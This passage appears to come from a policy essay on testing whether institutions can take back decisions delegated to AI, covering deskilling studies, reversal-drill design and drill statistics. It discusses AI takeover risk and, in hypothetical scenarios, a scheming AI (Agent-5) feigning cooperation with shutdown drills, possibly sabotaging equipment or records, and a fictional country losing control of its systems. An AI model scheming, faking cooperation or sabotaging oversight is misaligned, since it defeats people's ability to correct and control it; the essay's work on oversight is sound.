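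Christiano is less confident. He has said that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects people to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems, which can obscure what those systems are doing. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an interview in which he doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

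### Testing reserves with reversal drills

A more direct approach is to test whatever would have to work in an emergency. For example, people can do some of the work without AI, or an institution can take back a decision it has delegated and see what happens.

Tests without AI have revealed losses that would be hard to see while people were using it. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse. They also cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 21% when they worked without AI after using it for 12 weeks.

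Taking back a whole decision tests more than individual skill, because it also needs working equipment, legal authority and people who know how to cooperate. A useful drill would have several features:

1. An outside body picks the decision at random and gives little notice, so that the institution can't prepare for one rehearsed case.
2. People really make the decision and act on it. A discussion around a table only shows whether officials know the plan.
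3. The drill lasts long enough to use up any reserves. If warehouses hold ten days of food, a two-day drill could succeed even if nobody knew how to plan deliveries.
4. Inspectors measure the results without relying on the AI system's reports, for example by counting the lorries that arrive.
5. They record how long the change took, how much worse the work was and who did it. If everything depended on three planners close to retirement, the reserve is nearly gone.

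A few successful drills don't prove much. After 12 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The specimen verdict requires 95% of shutdown and retraining orders to work over five years. One drill a month would give each sector 60 drills in that time.

A scheming AI system might cooperate with a shutdown drill if it knew the shutdown was temporary. In December 2027 of the race ending, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. A drill that month might well have succeeded, and the committee might then have trusted Agent-5 even more. Drills are better evidence about people than about an AI system's intentions, because a system that is switched off can't do the planners' work for them, although it could have sabotaged their equipment or left them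 poor records beforehand.

Drills also give people practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. The 20% rule preserves 92% more skill, as the paper reports, but it would still leave people with less than a third of full skill. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

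Drills that switch off an AI system can do serious harm. A hospital that switched off a good diagnostic system might miss cancers, so it would be better to have doctors diagnose past cases unaided while the system stayed in use for current patients. For food or electricity, officials could start with one district and keep supplies ready in case the drill failed.

Suppose Plenty's parliament had held such a drill in year eight by taking harvest planning for one province back from the AI systems, and the crop had come in 30% short because too few human planners remained. Incomes across the country would still have risen that year, and surveys would still have found nine in ten people satisfied. But legislators would have learned that they were losing the ability to feed the country without AI, four years before they lost control of the systems at the end of year 12.
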